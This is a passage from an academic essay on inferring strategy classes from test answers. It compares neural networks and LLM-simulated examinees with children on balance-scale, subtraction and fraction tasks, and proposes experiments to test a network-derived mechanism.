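| Why answers can mislead in networks | Counterpart in people |
|---|---|
| Every answer is right | Tests that are too easy |
| The scoring ignores which wrong answer was given | Any test scored only as right or wrong |
| The strategy depends on the item | Children who remember some sums and count for others |
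| Gradual differences look like separate groups | Possibly children on the balance scale |
| Models from one family share errors | Pupils who share a teacher or textbook |
| Tokenizers split numbers differently | No close counterpart |

A failure caused by the tokenizer should not worry psychologists much. But scoring answers as just right or wrong would merge two groups of pupils who differ only in their wrong answers, as it would merge the two kinds of permutation model.

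Success with networks transfers less readily to children, who are rarely as consistent as the stable question-formation models, which scored 0% or 100% on the diagnostic sentences. Researchers could make the test more realistic by using as many networks and items as in a study of children, and by replacing some of the networks' answers with random ones. On balance-scale items with three possible answers, replacing 15% of the answers would reduce a perfect network to 90% correct. Real data would still be harder to classify if children's lapses come in runs, for instance when they get tired.

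### How alike people and language models are as test-takers

Recent comparisons suggest that language models are poor substitutes for a population of pupils. In *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested 18 models with up to 72 billion parameters on over 1,000 multiple-choice questions about reading, American history and economics. For each question, they compared the probability a model gave to the correct option with the share of human test-takers who chose it.

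The models' probabilities matched human success rates most closely on a set of reading questions for learners of English, where the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56. Even at 0.56, the probabilities account for only 31% of the variation in human success rates. On some history questions for fourth-graders, certain models were more confident of the right answer when the question was harder for the children.

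The models matched people's wrong answers even less well. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that gives every wrong option the same probability. Only a few of the largest models did significantly better than the baseline, and only on one set of questions. These are best-case results, because the researchers had adjusted each model's confidence to fit the human data as closely as possible. The poor match matters for strategy classes because wrong answers often reveal which strategy a person used.

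Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration*, tested eight newer model configurations on 15 fraction subtractions that 536 middle-school pupils had solved. They ran each configuration 536 times and asked it to predict a typical pupil's answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced only five different patterns of right and wrong answers, compared with 267 from the pupils, and 64.4% of its runs got everything right. Comparing only the spread of estimated ability would have hidden this lack of variety, because the standard deviation was 0.96 for the model and 1 for the pupils, which is almost the same.

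Zhou and colleagues then told the model which of five skills, such as borrowing from the whole number, each simulated pupil had. Assigning these skills at random raised the number of patterns to 133. In all eight configurations, the average scores for the combinations of skills had correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 with those expected of pupils.

A mixture model might well recover these groups, but that would only partly validate it, because the researchers know what they told the language model but not how it produced the answers. A language model told that a pupil cannot borrow might follow a faulty procedure, or it might work out the correct answer and then replace it with a plausible mistake. Researchers could investigate this in an open-weight model by patching.

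Even a perfect match in item difficulty would not show that two populations contain the same strategy classes. In the subtraction example from the beginning, the two classes of pupils solve 90% and 20% of borrowing problems. If the classes are equally common, 55% of all answers to such problems are right. A population of models that all have a 55% chance on each problem would have the same success rates but different patterns of answers:

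| Correct answers on two borrowing problems | Pupils in two classes | Models in one class |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 42.5% | 30.3% |
| One | 25% | 49.5% |
| Neither | 32.5% | 20.3% |

Comparisons of human and model responses should therefore include which answers occur together. A low correlation in difficulty is also limited evidence, since two populations can contain the same strategies in different proportions. The findings of Säuberli and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues are a good reason not to estimate the size of human strategy classes from language models. They weaken the claim about the method much less, because researchers can choose the networks and items themselves.

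### From a network's mechanism to a child's

A mechanism in a network is evidence only that the human mind could use the same strategy, but it can still rule out an argument about people. After Schapiro and McClelland's simulations, clusters in children's scores no longer prove that the children follow rules, though the simulations don't show that children lack rules.

Networks and children learn very differently. Dawson and Zimmerman's network needed about 2.6 million presentations of problems with their right answers, while a teacher can explain torque in one lesson. Different kinds of learning can lead to the same procedure, but the evidence that they did has to come from people.

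Errors provide some of that evidence. The cascade-correlation networks' trouble with balance items, for example, counts against them as models of children. A network that makes the same errors as children is a better candidate, but two different mechanisms can share errors, as the buggy rule and the addition rule do. The network's mechanism should therefore also predict something new that psychologists can test in people.

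Dawson and Zimmerman's network suggests a prediction of this kind. If it does add logarithms, its signals depend on the ratio of the torques. Two problems could test whether people do something similar:

| | 3 weights at distance 1, 2 at distance 3 | 4 weights at distance 3, 3 at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in weight | 1 | 1 |
| Difference in distance | 2 | 2 |
| Torques | 3 and 6 | 12 and 15 |
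| Difference in torque | 3 | 3 |
| Ratio of torques | 2 | 1.25 |

In Hofman and colleagues' weighted-sum model, a child gives the same answer to both problems for any value of α. A child who is sensitive only to the difference in torque should find them equally hard. If children instead combine something like logarithms, with some noise, they should make more mistakes on the problem with torques of 12 and 15 than on the other.

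Children who multiply might also make more mistakes on that problem because the numbers are larger. Psychologists could reduce this risk by setting a time limit too short for multiplication and by using many such pairs. If children still did worse when the ratio was closer to 1, the network would have led to new evidence about how they solve the task. If they did equally well on both kinds of problem, adding logarithms would remain a strategy that a network can learn but these children probably don't use.
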